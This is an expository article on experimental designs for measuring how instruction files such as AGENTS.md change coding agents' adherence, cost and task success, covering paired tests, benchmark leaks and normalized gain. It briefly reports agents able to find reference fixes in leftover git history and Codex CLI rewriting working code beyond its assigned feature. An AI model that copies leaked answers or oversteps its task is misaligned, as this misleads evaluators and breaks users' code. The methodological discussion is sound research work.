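# Ablation and Counterfactual Designs for Measuring How Written Instructions Affect AI Agents

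## What it means for an instruction to have an effect

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do programming work. It reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. Developers steer these agents with written guidance, most often in an instruction file, which is a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent software loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 public GitHub repositories that include one. Ablation and counterfactual designs are experiments that measure what such guidance changes by running an agent on the same work with the guidance present, absent or altered, and comparing the results.

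Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The project's AGENTS.md contains the line "Run the tests before you finish", and the agent runs the tests before it finishes. We can't tell from one session whether the line caused this, because the agent may run tests on every project it works on.

Models differ greatly in what they do with little or no prompting. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 bug reports, using a standard prompt that briefly recommended testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 83.6% and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. A developer who added "write a test file" to a project using Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore see compliance on about five tasks in six even if the instruction had no effect. With GPT-5.2, almost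 any new test file would be a sign that something had changed.

The agent in the example may also have run the tests because of instructions that the developer never saw. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, define a coding agent as "a language model inside a harness". The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, loads its instructions and runs it as an agent, and it also sends instructions of its own. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. Depending on the agent, between 12% and 30% of the harness's instruction text in the median release concerned how to analyze, change and verify code.

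### The counterfactual definition

The instruction effect is the difference between what happens with an instruction and what would have happened without it. The instruction can be a whole file or a single rule, which is one requirement narrow enough for a judge to say whether the agent followed it. Each run either includes the instruction or omits it, so an experiment has at least two versions, called arms. The baseline arm omits the instruction.

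For task $i$, write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome with the instruction and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome without it. $Y$ might be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be a cost or a count of test runs. The effect on that task, and the average over $N$ tasks that a study tries to estimate, are

$$\tau_i = E[Y_i(1)] - E[Y_i(0)], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i .$$

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for simulated societies, where a rule is one sentence in each agent's profile. The rule's effect is the outcome of a run with that sentence minus the outcome of a matched run without it, averaged over combinations of model and prompt wording instead of over coding tasks.

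In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention (say, `print` for status messages) and the existing code used another (logging). Two agents added a feature to each project, with and without an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. That sentence gave existing code precedence over documentation. Across 320 runs, 4.2% of the agents' choices matched the existing code without the sentence, and 91.4% did with it. The estimated effect of the sentence is the difference, 87.2 percentage points.

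Both terms in the formula are expectations because the same agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve unchanged setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a setup's worst run and its best. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the variation. For one setup, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the issues but all five succeeded on only 15.5%, so identical attempts gave mixed results on more than a third of the benchmark.

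One run per arm can get the direction of an effect wrong. If an agent solves a task 60% of the time without a file and 70% of the time with it, the true effect on that task is +0.10, but a single run per arm can only show +1, 0 or −1. The chance that only the run with the file succeeds is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. The chance that only the run without it succeeds is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so a helpful file will appear to break the task almost one time in five. A study needs many tasks, many runs or both to estimate the average effect reliably. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a similar problem when they compared agents on a single machine-learning task. With three runs of each, the weaker of two agent-model pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

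An estimated effect is also specific to one combination of model, harness and set of tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, on the same 15 tasks. On 6 of them, one agent had mixed results while the other always succeeded or always failed. A context file has little room to change a result that never varies, so the same file on the same tasks could show an effect with one agent and none with the other.

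The harness can change an instruction's effect even when the model stays fixed. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's built-in policy on code comments changed five times. In 186 of the 493 releases they captured, the policy was to add no comments unless asked. From a later release, it was to match the comment density of the surrounding code. A project rule against comments would be redundant under the older policy but not under the newer one, so its measured effect would probably differ between releases even with the same model, file and tasks.

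### Adherence, process and task success

$Y$ can stand for quite different things, and an instruction can move one of them without touching the others.

Adherence is whether the agent did what a rule says, regardless of how the task turned out. Process outcomes describe how the agent worked, including the steps it took, the tokens and money it spent, and the number of times it ran the tests. Task success is whether the finished work meets its real requirement. Researchers usually judge this by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on its code after it stops.

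Chen and colleagues have data on all three. They added an instruction to GPT-5.2's prompt to write at least one new test file and compared the results with the standard prompt on the same 500 tasks:

| Outcome for GPT-5.2 | Standard prompt | Told to write a test file |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a new test file (adherence) | 12 | 478 |
| Average output tokens per task (process) | 24,550 | 29,415 |
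| Tasks solved (task success) | 359 | 359 |

Each arm had only one run per task, the baseline runs came from a public leaderboard, and the software release and provider route varied somewhat across the study's comparisons. The researchers therefore decline to attribute the differences between arms solely to the prompt. Noise or a change of provider seem unlikely to explain the rise in test writing from 12 tasks to 478, but they could more easily explain the 20% rise in output tokens. The last row shows no change in task success, with a 95% interval of −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

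Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from repositories whose developers had written instruction files. With the developers' file in place, the agents ran more tests and searched more files, and cost rose by as much as 19%. Task success rose by 2.4 points on average, a difference well within what chance could produce. The agents also used project-specific tools more often with a file than without one, which is the stronger evidence that they followed the instructions. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't, but projects whose files mention uv are presumably the projects that use uv, so the mention may not have caused all of the difference.

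Process effects can also go in either direction. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reports higher costs, while *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compares completion times with and without the file and reports gains in efficiency. In one of Khatri's three repositories, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often, 2.44 times per session compared with 3.67 without the file. Khatri noticed this after the fact, and the paired comparison covers only four tasks, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Over all of Claude Code's tasks, the success rate rose only slightly, from 53.3% to 55.6%.

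### Paired tasks and McNemar's test

Some tasks are much harder than others, so if the arms used different tasks, a chance difference in difficulty could hide the effect of any file. Most of these studies therefore use a paired design, in which every task runs in every arm and the researcher calculates the difference between arms on each task before averaging.

With one run per arm and a pass-or-fail outcome, each task lands in one of four cells. Here is an invented study of 50 tasks:

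| | Solved without the file | Failed without the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the file** | 24 | 9 |
| **Failed with the file** | 3 | 14 |

The agent solved 33 of the 50 tasks with the file and 27 without it, a gain of 12 percentage points. The result was the same in both arms for 38 tasks, so the whole gain comes from the other 12, called discordant pairs. The agent solved nine of these only with the file and three only without it, so the gain is (9 − 3)/50, or 12 points.

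McNemar's exact test uses only these discordant pairs. If the file makes no difference to any task, the two runs of a task will still sometimes disagree because agents vary, but each disagreement is equally likely to favor either run. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the test as a check on whether the split is consistent with a fair coin. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely sequences, and 299 of them have nine or more heads. A two-sided test also counts the 299 with nine or more tails, since the file could have done harm, so p = 598/4,096, or about 0.15.

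If the file did nothing, about one in seven studies with 12 discordant tasks would still show a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3. That is too often for most researchers to rule out chance, since they conventionally want a p-value below 0.05. The result does not mean there is a 15% probability that the file is useless or an 85% probability that it works, and it does not show that the file has no effect. The best single estimate from this study is still a gain of 12 points, but there is too little data to distinguish that gain from chance.

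A split of 10 to 2 would have given p = 0.04. A more lopsided split can make up for having fewer discordant pairs. In a teaching example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 cases that the other gets wrong and breaks 1 that the other gets right, which also gives p = 0.04. With five or fewer discordant pairs, p stays above 0.05 even if they all go the same way.

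Comparing results task by task also guards against reading too much into equal totals. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but Chen and colleagues found 27 tasks that it solved only with the new instruction and 27 that it solved only without it. Writing tests may help on some bugs and hurt on others, or the differences may be chance, since two runs under an identical prompt would also disagree on a good number of tasks. One run per task in each arm isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. When a study has several runs per task in each arm, the simple version of McNemar's test no longer fits. Khatri, for example, averaged three runs into one value per task and arm and then used other paired tests.

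### Rival explanations

Even a large, statistically reliable difference does not show what caused it. For example, if agents rerun the tests in sessions that include the developer's line about doing so, their reason for rerunning them could still be unclear.

A model that does what an instruction says might have done it anyway, as with Claude Opus 4.5 and its test files. The baseline arm is there to detect this. Xu and Wu also used each kind of convention in both directions across their projects. The file required `print` in some projects and logging in others, so that a model's general preference for one could not be mistaken for obedience.

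An instruction file can affect an agent whatever it says, because it adds words to the model's input and gives the agent one more thing to read. Gloaguen and colleagues saw a version of this in the logs of GPT-5.1 mini. When an instruction file was present, the agent issued several commands to find it and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already included the contents in the model's input. Those extra steps count as an effect of the file but may have nothing to do with its content. A comparison with an empty baseline can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of having a file at all. Separating them requires a placebo file of similar length and form that leaves out the content under study.

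When an instruction changes an agent's behavior, the cause may be its wording rather than its meaning. Liu and colleagues reworded their rules in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and for one rule, about disliking unequal outcomes, different versions moved the result in opposite directions. Moving the same sentence to another place in the profile could also change its effect. These were simulated social games, not coding tasks, so the size of the problem may differ for coding agents, but testing a single phrasing can't show whether the wording or the meaning caused the effect.

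Finally, the agent may follow a rule but miss its goal. Xu and Wu found that in 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, Codex CLI went beyond the new feature and rewrote working code to match the outdated instruction file. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Scoring only adherence would have counted the rewrites in the file's favour.

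## Running the same task with and without the instruction file

The simplest experiment on an instruction file runs the same task in two copies of a repository, one with the file and one without. In a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a developer made two clones of teamxray, an extension for the VS Code editor, and added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one of them. The developer then gave GitHub's Copilot command-line agent the same prompt in each clone, starting from the same commit. The developer chose this agent because it reports credits, tokens and elapsed time for every run and is easy to script for repeated trials.

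Larger studies run many tasks with and without the instruction file. They usually take the tasks from merged pull requests, which are code changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. Each task comes with a known solution, and some come with tests.

### The procedure, step by step

The researcher first returns the repository to its state just before the maintainers merged the change. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 124 pull requests and used the version of AGENTS.md that existed at each commit. A later version could reveal part of the answer if the maintainers had updated it to reflect the change.

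The researcher next creates the arms. If the repository already has an instruction file, the researcher keeps it in one arm and deletes it in the other. If it has none, the researcher adds one. Gloaguen and colleagues had to add files for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues from 11 popular Python repositories, because none of those repositories had an instruction file written by its developers.

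Deleting the instruction file from the working folder may not keep it from the agent. The last commit still contains it, so an agent that runs `git status` will see that AGENTS.md is missing and can restore it with one command. Committing the deletion and discarding the earlier history prevents this.

Both arms use the same model, harness, prompt, tools and scoring method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the main success metric, the measures of resource use and the exact revision of the file before the first run. Otherwise, a researcher who measures success, tokens, time and steps can pick whichever one happened to change. The tasks also have to involve what the file covers, because a file full of warnings about database migrations can't show much benefit on tasks that never touch the database.

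Each run needs a clean environment so that one run can't affect the next. Lulla and colleagues started a new Docker container for each repository and discarded the agent's changes between tasks. Khatri also removed stored credentials, stopped the agent from committing or pushing code, and cut off access to GitHub, where the agent could have looked up the merged pull request.

Khatri used hidden tests to determine whether a run succeeded. After the agent stopped, Khatri saved its changes, restored the test files to their original state, added the tests from the real pull request and ran them. Restoring the files matters because the agent may have edited them. A run succeeded only if every test passed.

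Many pull requests in smaller projects have no tests. For those, Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent write some, and checked that the new tests failed on the old code and passed on the maintainers' solution. They then reviewed the tests by hand and loosened them in 25 of 138 tasks. In one case, the test had required a particular error message, so a correct solution that worded the message differently would have failed.

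Tests of this kind measure whether the code works, but they usually can't detect whether it follows the project's naming conventions or avoids a deprecated library. An instruction file made up mostly of such rules could do what its developers wanted and still have no measurable effect on task success.

Finally, the researcher compares the arms within each task and checks the logs to see whether the agent received the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that evidence that the agent read and followed the file establishes only that the treatment was delivered. The researcher has to judge whether the file was worth having from the success and cost results.

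### What can break the comparison

The information in an instruction file can still be available to the agent after the file is deleted. If the README also explains how to run the tests, an agent in the baseline arm can find out there, and the file will seem to contribute little.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating instruction files from the full repositories, then removing all the repositories' Markdown files, example code and documentation folders, so that the generated file was the only documentation left. They ran three agents and excluded Claude Code because of its cost. In this setting, generated files raised task success by an average of 2.7 percentage points and did better than the developers' own files. With the documentation in place, generated files had slightly lowered success.

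This pattern fits the idea that generated files mostly repeat what is already in the repository, though the evidence is fairly weak. A gain of 2.7 points across three agents is hardly larger than the gain from developers' files in the main experiment, which could easily be chance. But the test does show that a file's effect in a documented repository should be estimated separately from its effect when it is the only documentation. The first effect is the one that matters to a developer with a good README.

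The agent can also get the same instructions from two places. Some repositories have both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, or further copies in subfolders, so deleting one file can leave the baseline arm with most of the guidance. Lulla and colleagues therefore kept only repositories with a single AGENTS.md in the root folder, which cut their sample from 132 to 89. Khatri put the file's text directly into the agent's prompt and removed the file from the workspace in every arm so that the agent could not read it again.

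Git history is a more serious leak because it can contain the solution. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the containers for SWE-bench-Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 tasks, still held later commits for the non-Python repositories, including the reference fixes. An agent could take a pull request number from the task description and search the local history for the matching commit. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed this history and reran eight models in the same harness. None scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 points.

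*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the same leak in SWE-Bench-Pro and a way to close it without changing the files the agent works on. The researchers delete all remote links, branches and tags, then recreate one local branch at the original commit.

A leak like this can distort the measured difference between the arms even though it exists in both. No instruction file can help on a task that the agent can solve by copying the fix. The leak can also favor one arm. If the file recommends reading the commit history to learn the project's style, agents with the file will find the fix more often.

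Agents are also harder to compare when they receive the instructions through different channels. Khatri added the instructions to Claude Code's system prompt, where a harness normally puts its own standing instructions. Codex has no option for this, so Khatri put them at the start of the user's request instead. A model may give different weight to text in the two places. If the file had helped one agent and not the other, the channel could have been the reason. Comparisons between arms of the same agent are safer, because the channel is the same whenever the full file is present.

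### CTXBENCH and the three kinds of file

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They built a benchmark, CTXBENCH, by filtering 5,694 pull requests down to 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had committed instruction files. The files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

Each agent attempted every CTXBENCH task three times: with no instruction file, with a generated file, and with the developers' file. The generated file came from the command that the agent's maker recommends, such as `/init`, which has the agent explore the repository and write its own instructions. SWE-bench Lite allowed only a comparison between no file and a generated file.

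| Tasks solved | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated | CTXBENCH, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
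| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the generated files nor the developers' files changed average success by a statistically significant amount. Generated files lowered it by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by about 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21).

The gain from developers' files also depends heavily on one agent. Across 552 attempts, the four agents solved 13 more tasks with the files than without them, and Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, accounts for 11 of those. Claude Code solved four fewer tasks with the developers' file than without it. Weaker models may gain more from written guidance, but four agents with one run per task provide far too little evidence to establish that.

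The only significant difference in success is that agents succeeded more often with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe the margin as 7%, which is a relative figure equivalent to 4.2 percentage points.

The researchers computed this p-value with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares two arms within separate groups, called strata, and then combines the results. They don't state how they defined the strata, and how far the p-value can be trusted depends on that definition. If each agent is a stratum, the test ignores that both arms contain the same tasks. If each stratum is one agent on one task, the test is essentially McNemar's test and uses only the discordant pairs.

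With agents as strata, the published success rates give p = 0.15 for developers' files against generated files, instead of the reported 0.038, and p = 0.42 for developers' files against no file, instead of the reported 0.21. This rules out agents as the strata, so they were probably individual tasks, which would be the right choice for a paired design.

I would still treat the p-value of 0.038 as weak evidence, since it is the smallest of four and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

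 The results also aren't independent, because all four agents worked on the same 138 tasks with files from the same 12 repositories.

The evidence on cost is much stronger. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite (p < 0.00001) and 23% on CTXBENCH (p = 0.0006). Developers' files raised it too (p = 0.013). Gloaguen and colleagues describe that increase as "at most 19%", but in their own cost figures 19% is the average over the four agents. The cost per task rose 42% for GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54, and from $0.18 to $0.19 for GPT-5.1 mini.

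The logs suggest why runs with an instruction file cost more. Besides the extra testing and searching, agents read more files and took about three more steps per task. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Agents followed the files' tool recommendations too. As with uv, they used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them, compared with fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. It therefore seems unlikely that success stayed flat because the agents ignored the files.

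Codebase overviews, which appear in 8 of the 12 developers' files, did not noticeably help agents find the relevant files. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real fix had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent, and they increased it for GPT-5.1 mini.

The study's claims have softened since it first appeared. *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (Osmani, 2026) summarized it in February, reporting a 2–3% loss from generated files and a gain of about 4% from developers' files. In the abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, Gloaguen and colleagues reported "no improvement" in success and concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The latest version has the smaller effects given above, and its abstract concludes that the files do "not generally improve task success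 rates" but are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices. People who cite the study as proof that instruction files make agents worse are claiming more than its current results support.

### Three ways to deliver the same guidance

Khatri's experiment, from July 2026, is much smaller but repeats each task three times in each arm. It also varies how the agent gets the guidance. The baseline arm provides none, the "always on" arm puts the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and the "selective" arm puts a set of wiki pages in the workspace and a short hint in the prompt to consult them.

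Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 tasks and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted those and two more, all from three Python repositories. That made 288 scored runs:

| Runs passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Always on | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Selective | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Neither agent's results differed significantly between arms (p = 1.00 for Claude Code and 0.66 for Codex). Khatri also used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin, and put the effect below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These bounds are tentative, because Khatri presents them as descriptive and the power simulation suggests that the study could easily miss effects larger than these.

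Khatri acknowledges a confound in the selective arm. The wiki in that arm matched the AGENTS.md in only one of the three repositories. In the other two, it was a broader, automatically generated text about 10 and 18 times as long. Any difference between the selective and always-on arms could therefore come from how the agent got the text or from the text itself.

Khatri argues that the larger wiki strengthens the null result on correctness, because the agents did no better even with more material. That would follow if extra text could only help, but it can also distract an agent or contain mistakes. A benefit from reading on demand might therefore have cancelled out some harm from the longer text. The comparison between the baseline and always-on arms doesn't have this problem.

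To find out why the guidance made so little difference, Khatri looked at near-misses, meaning runs that failed only one to four of the hidden tests. If agents were failing for want of some fact about the project, these are the runs where a good file should have made the difference. Khatri describes four such tasks:

- In one, the agent built an entire optimization for a compiler but introduced a bug.
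- In another, it had to refresh a login token before the token expired, and instead wrote code that retried after a failure.
- In a third, it knew which arguments the compiler should reject but connected the check incorrectly.
- The last required difficult reasoning about types.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository. As a further check, Khatri reran the second and third of these tasks with both agents, running each task three times per arm. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed the compiler task every time. It passed the token task twice with no guidance, once with the full file and never with the wiki. Three runs per arm are too few to say that the guidance did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

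The conclusion about skill seems right for the compiler bug and the type reasoning. It is less convincing for the login token, where the agent wrote working code in the wrong pattern. One sentence in the file, such as "refresh tokens before they expire", might well have fixed that. The real file apparently contained nothing that helped, so the rerun shows only that this particular file couldn't fix the failure. Khatri leaves open whether guidance written for a specific task would help. The triage is also based on one person's reading of four tasks, and it leaves out the runs that failed by a wider margin.

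### Why two studies disagree about cost

Lulla and colleagues found that agents with an instruction file finished faster and produced less output. They ran Codex with the GPT-5.2-Codex model on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md:

| Per task | Without the file | With the file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 98.6 s | 70.3 s | −28.6% |
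| Mean time | 162.9 s | 129.9 s | −20.3% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20.1% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |
| Mean input tokens | 353,010 | 318,652 | −9.7% |

Only the reductions in time and output tokens were statistically significant. Median total token use was just 1.3% higher with the file. Mean token counts fell by more than the medians, and Lulla and colleagues infer that the file mainly shortened a small number of runs that would otherwise have used very many tokens.

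They inspected 50 of the outputs to confirm that the agent had made real changes, which rules out empty or aborted runs, but they did not score correctness. If an agent finished sooner because it skipped a necessary check, that would count as an efficiency gain.

The two studies disagree, at least in their averages, even though Lulla and colleagues report time and tokens while Gloaguen and colleagues report dollars. In the Lulla data, the mean numbers of ordinary input tokens, cached input tokens (which providers charge less for) and output tokens were all lower with the instruction file. The average bill would therefore have been lower with the file at any set of prices, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that it was higher.

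Khatri instead attributes the difference to the agents, saying that Lulla and colleagues tested a Codex agent and Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude agents. This misdescribes the second study, in which only one of the four agents ran a Claude model and two ran in Codex. Changing the harness can reverse a cost effect. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), Headroom, a tool meant to save tokens, raised the cost per successful task by 46% in Claude Code and lowered it by about 12% in Codex. But of Gloaguen and colleagues' four agents, GPT-5.2 in Codex had the largest cost increase, and it is very close to the setup that Lulla and colleagues used.

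Khatri also suggests that the efficiency gain comes from the mechanics of adding text to a prompt. However, a longer prompt means more input tokens, which might explain higher costs but not shorter runs with less output. A third suggestion, that tasks of borderline difficulty differ between agents, concerns success rates, which Lulla and colleagues didn't measure.

Osmani attributes the difference to who wrote the files. By this explanation, Lulla and colleagues tested files that developers had maintained by hand and that contained project knowledge an agent couldn't easily discover, while Gloaguen and colleagues tested generated files that repeated the documentation. The explanation fits the experiment with the documentation removed. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested developers' files, and those raised costs nearly as much as the generated ones.

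The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, while the changes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines and reached 1,973. On a small change, finding the right place to edit may take most of the effort, so a description of the repository could save a larger share of it. Lulla and colleagues speculate that their files reduced exploration, but they haven't analyzed the logs to check, and the step counts from CTXBENCH don't support the idea.

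Chance may account for part of the gap. GPT-5.2's costs on CTXBENCH were $0.38 ± 0.11 without a file and $0.54 ± 0.23 with the developers' file, so the 42% increase is uncertain. Lulla and colleagues describe no repeated runs, and a few long sessions can shift their means considerably. But noise in one agent's costs can't explain why costs rose for all four agents in the CTXBENCH study.

The most plausible remaining explanation is that the effect depends on what the rules ask for. A rule to run the full test suite adds work, but a warning that the suite takes 20 minutes can reduce it, as seems to have happened with Claude Code in one of Khatri's repositories. Rules also added work in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simple agent on 100 short programming problems with and without handwritten rules from a public collection.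 With the rules, the average solution grew from 36 lines to 69 and token use rose by 64%, while the pass rate went from 47% to 45%. These problems involve no repository to explore, so the extra tokens probably reflect longer code. However, the reported results for each arm come from whichever of four models had the highest pass rate, so the two arms may have used different models.

Testing this explanation would require sorting the rules in each file by whether they add or remove work, then checking whether that predicts the change in cost. Neither Lulla and colleagues nor Gloaguen and colleagues did this for the developers' files.

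## Ceiling and floor effects in the no-instruction baseline

An instruction can raise adherence only in runs where the agent would not have followed it anyway. If an agent follows a rule in 98% of runs without seeing it, adding the rule can raise adherence by at most 2 percentage points. Researchers call a baseline that high a ceiling. A floor is a baseline so low that the instruction has little chance of raising it.

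Adherence and task success each have their own ceiling. If an agent always runs the tests without being told to, a rule about testing can't improve its adherence, even if it fails most of its tasks. An instruction file might also get an agent to follow ten rules it would otherwise have broken without changing which tasks it solves, because it could already solve the easy ones and couldn't solve the hard ones with any file. A study that measures both outcomes therefore needs a no-instruction baseline for each.

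### Default behavior and raw adherence

A model's default behavior is what it does when it has no instruction on the matter. Suppose a project has two rules, and a developer measures how often the agent follows each one with and without the rule in the file (the numbers are invented):

| Rule | Followed without it | Followed with it | Effect | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before you finish | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 0.60 |
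| Add an entry to the changelog | 5% | 65% | 60 points | 0.63 |

Over 100 sessions, the changelog rule adds 60 compliant sessions and the testing rule adds 6. A developer who looked only at sessions with the file might still decide that the changelog rule needs rewriting, because compliance in those sessions is 65% for the changelog rule and 96% for the testing rule.

Most data on adherence in real projects has no baseline. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in projects with instruction files. On average, agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. Some of the always-followed instructions probably describe what the agents do anyway, and these commits can't show which ones. The never-followed instructions are easier to interpret, since an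 instruction with 0% adherence can't have raised adherence.

Reading a rule doesn't reliably show whether a model needs it. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. They wrote tasks for each skill and had a language model remove any scoring item that it expected a competent attempt to satisfy without the skill. Of the 6,802 items left, 10.0% were still satisfied by all four models on every run without the skill. For example, one skill banned the `any` type in TypeScript code, which the models already avoided.

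A researcher can guarantee a baseline near zero by requiring an arbitrary marker that no model writes unprompted, but then the experiment measures the effect of an artificial rule. For ordinary rules, the only way to learn the agent's default behavior is to run it without the rule.

### Normalized gain and when it misleads

The last column of the table gives the improvement as a share of the room available for it:

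$$g = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the rate without the rule and $p_1$ the rate with it. The measure comes from physics teaching. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, gives the example of a class that scores 44% before a course and 63% after it. The class gained 19 points out of a possible 56, so $g$ = 0.34.

For rules, $g$ is the share of violations that the rule removes. The testing rule cuts violations from 10% of sessions to 4%, and the changelog rule cuts them from 95% to 35%, so $g$ is about 0.6 for both. $g$ is a reasonable way to compare how strongly an agent responds to two rules with different defaults, but it's a poor guide to which rule is worth keeping, because it doesn't show that the changelog rule changes ten times as many sessions.

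The value of $g$ is also unstable when the baseline is near the ceiling. With 100 sessions per arm, the baseline for the testing rule could easily come out at 93% instead of 90%, which would lower $g$ from 0.60 to 0.43. The same three-point error in the changelog rule's baseline would lower $g$ only from 0.63 to 0.62.

$g$ handles losses worse than gains. If a rule lowers adherence from 90% to 80%, $g$ is −1.0, but if it lowers adherence from 20% to 10%, $g$ is only −0.125. If the baseline is perfect, any loss gives minus infinity. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a variant called normalized change, which divides losses by the starting score instead. The same two losses then come to −0.11 and −0.50.

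Normalizing can also reverse a ranking. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skills. In the OpenHands harness, skills raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate by 23.2 points and GPT-5.5's by 15.8. But GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, so its normalized gain was slightly higher, at 32.6% against 31.8%.

Hake argued that $g$ makes groups with different starting points comparable, but later work disputes this. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) analyzed test scores from 4,551 students and found that $g$ favored groups with high starting scores. It also cites earlier work that found the opposite bias. Reporting $p_0$ and $p_1$ avoids this dispute, since readers can calculate either measure from them.

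### Harness-IF and Against-Prior Accuracy

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to correct for default behavior across a whole benchmark. They started from rules in public instruction files and contributor guides, added others with the help of a language model, and ended up with a library of 642. They then built 60 coding items, each a realistic job that unfolds over several user messages. Each item gives the agent 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files and the user's messages. (A separate pilot set these channels against each other.)

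Twelve models attempted every item three times, for 2,160 runs. The scoring produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules. It skipped a rule in any run where the agent had no opportunity to follow or break it.

Huang and colleagues found the models' defaults by rerunning the tasks without the target rule on nine model builds, which they call probe builds. When at least five of the nine agreed, the researchers labeled the rule "align-prior" if it matched the default and "against-prior" if it opposed it. The final library has 115 align-prior rules, 282 against-prior rules and 245 neutral ones.

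Against-Prior Accuracy, or AP-Acc, is adherence calculated over the against-prior rules alone:

$$\text{AP-Acc} = \frac{F}{F + B}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of verdicts in which the agent followed an against-prior rule, and $B$ is the number in which it broke one. Ordinary accuracy uses the same formula but counts verdicts on all rules.

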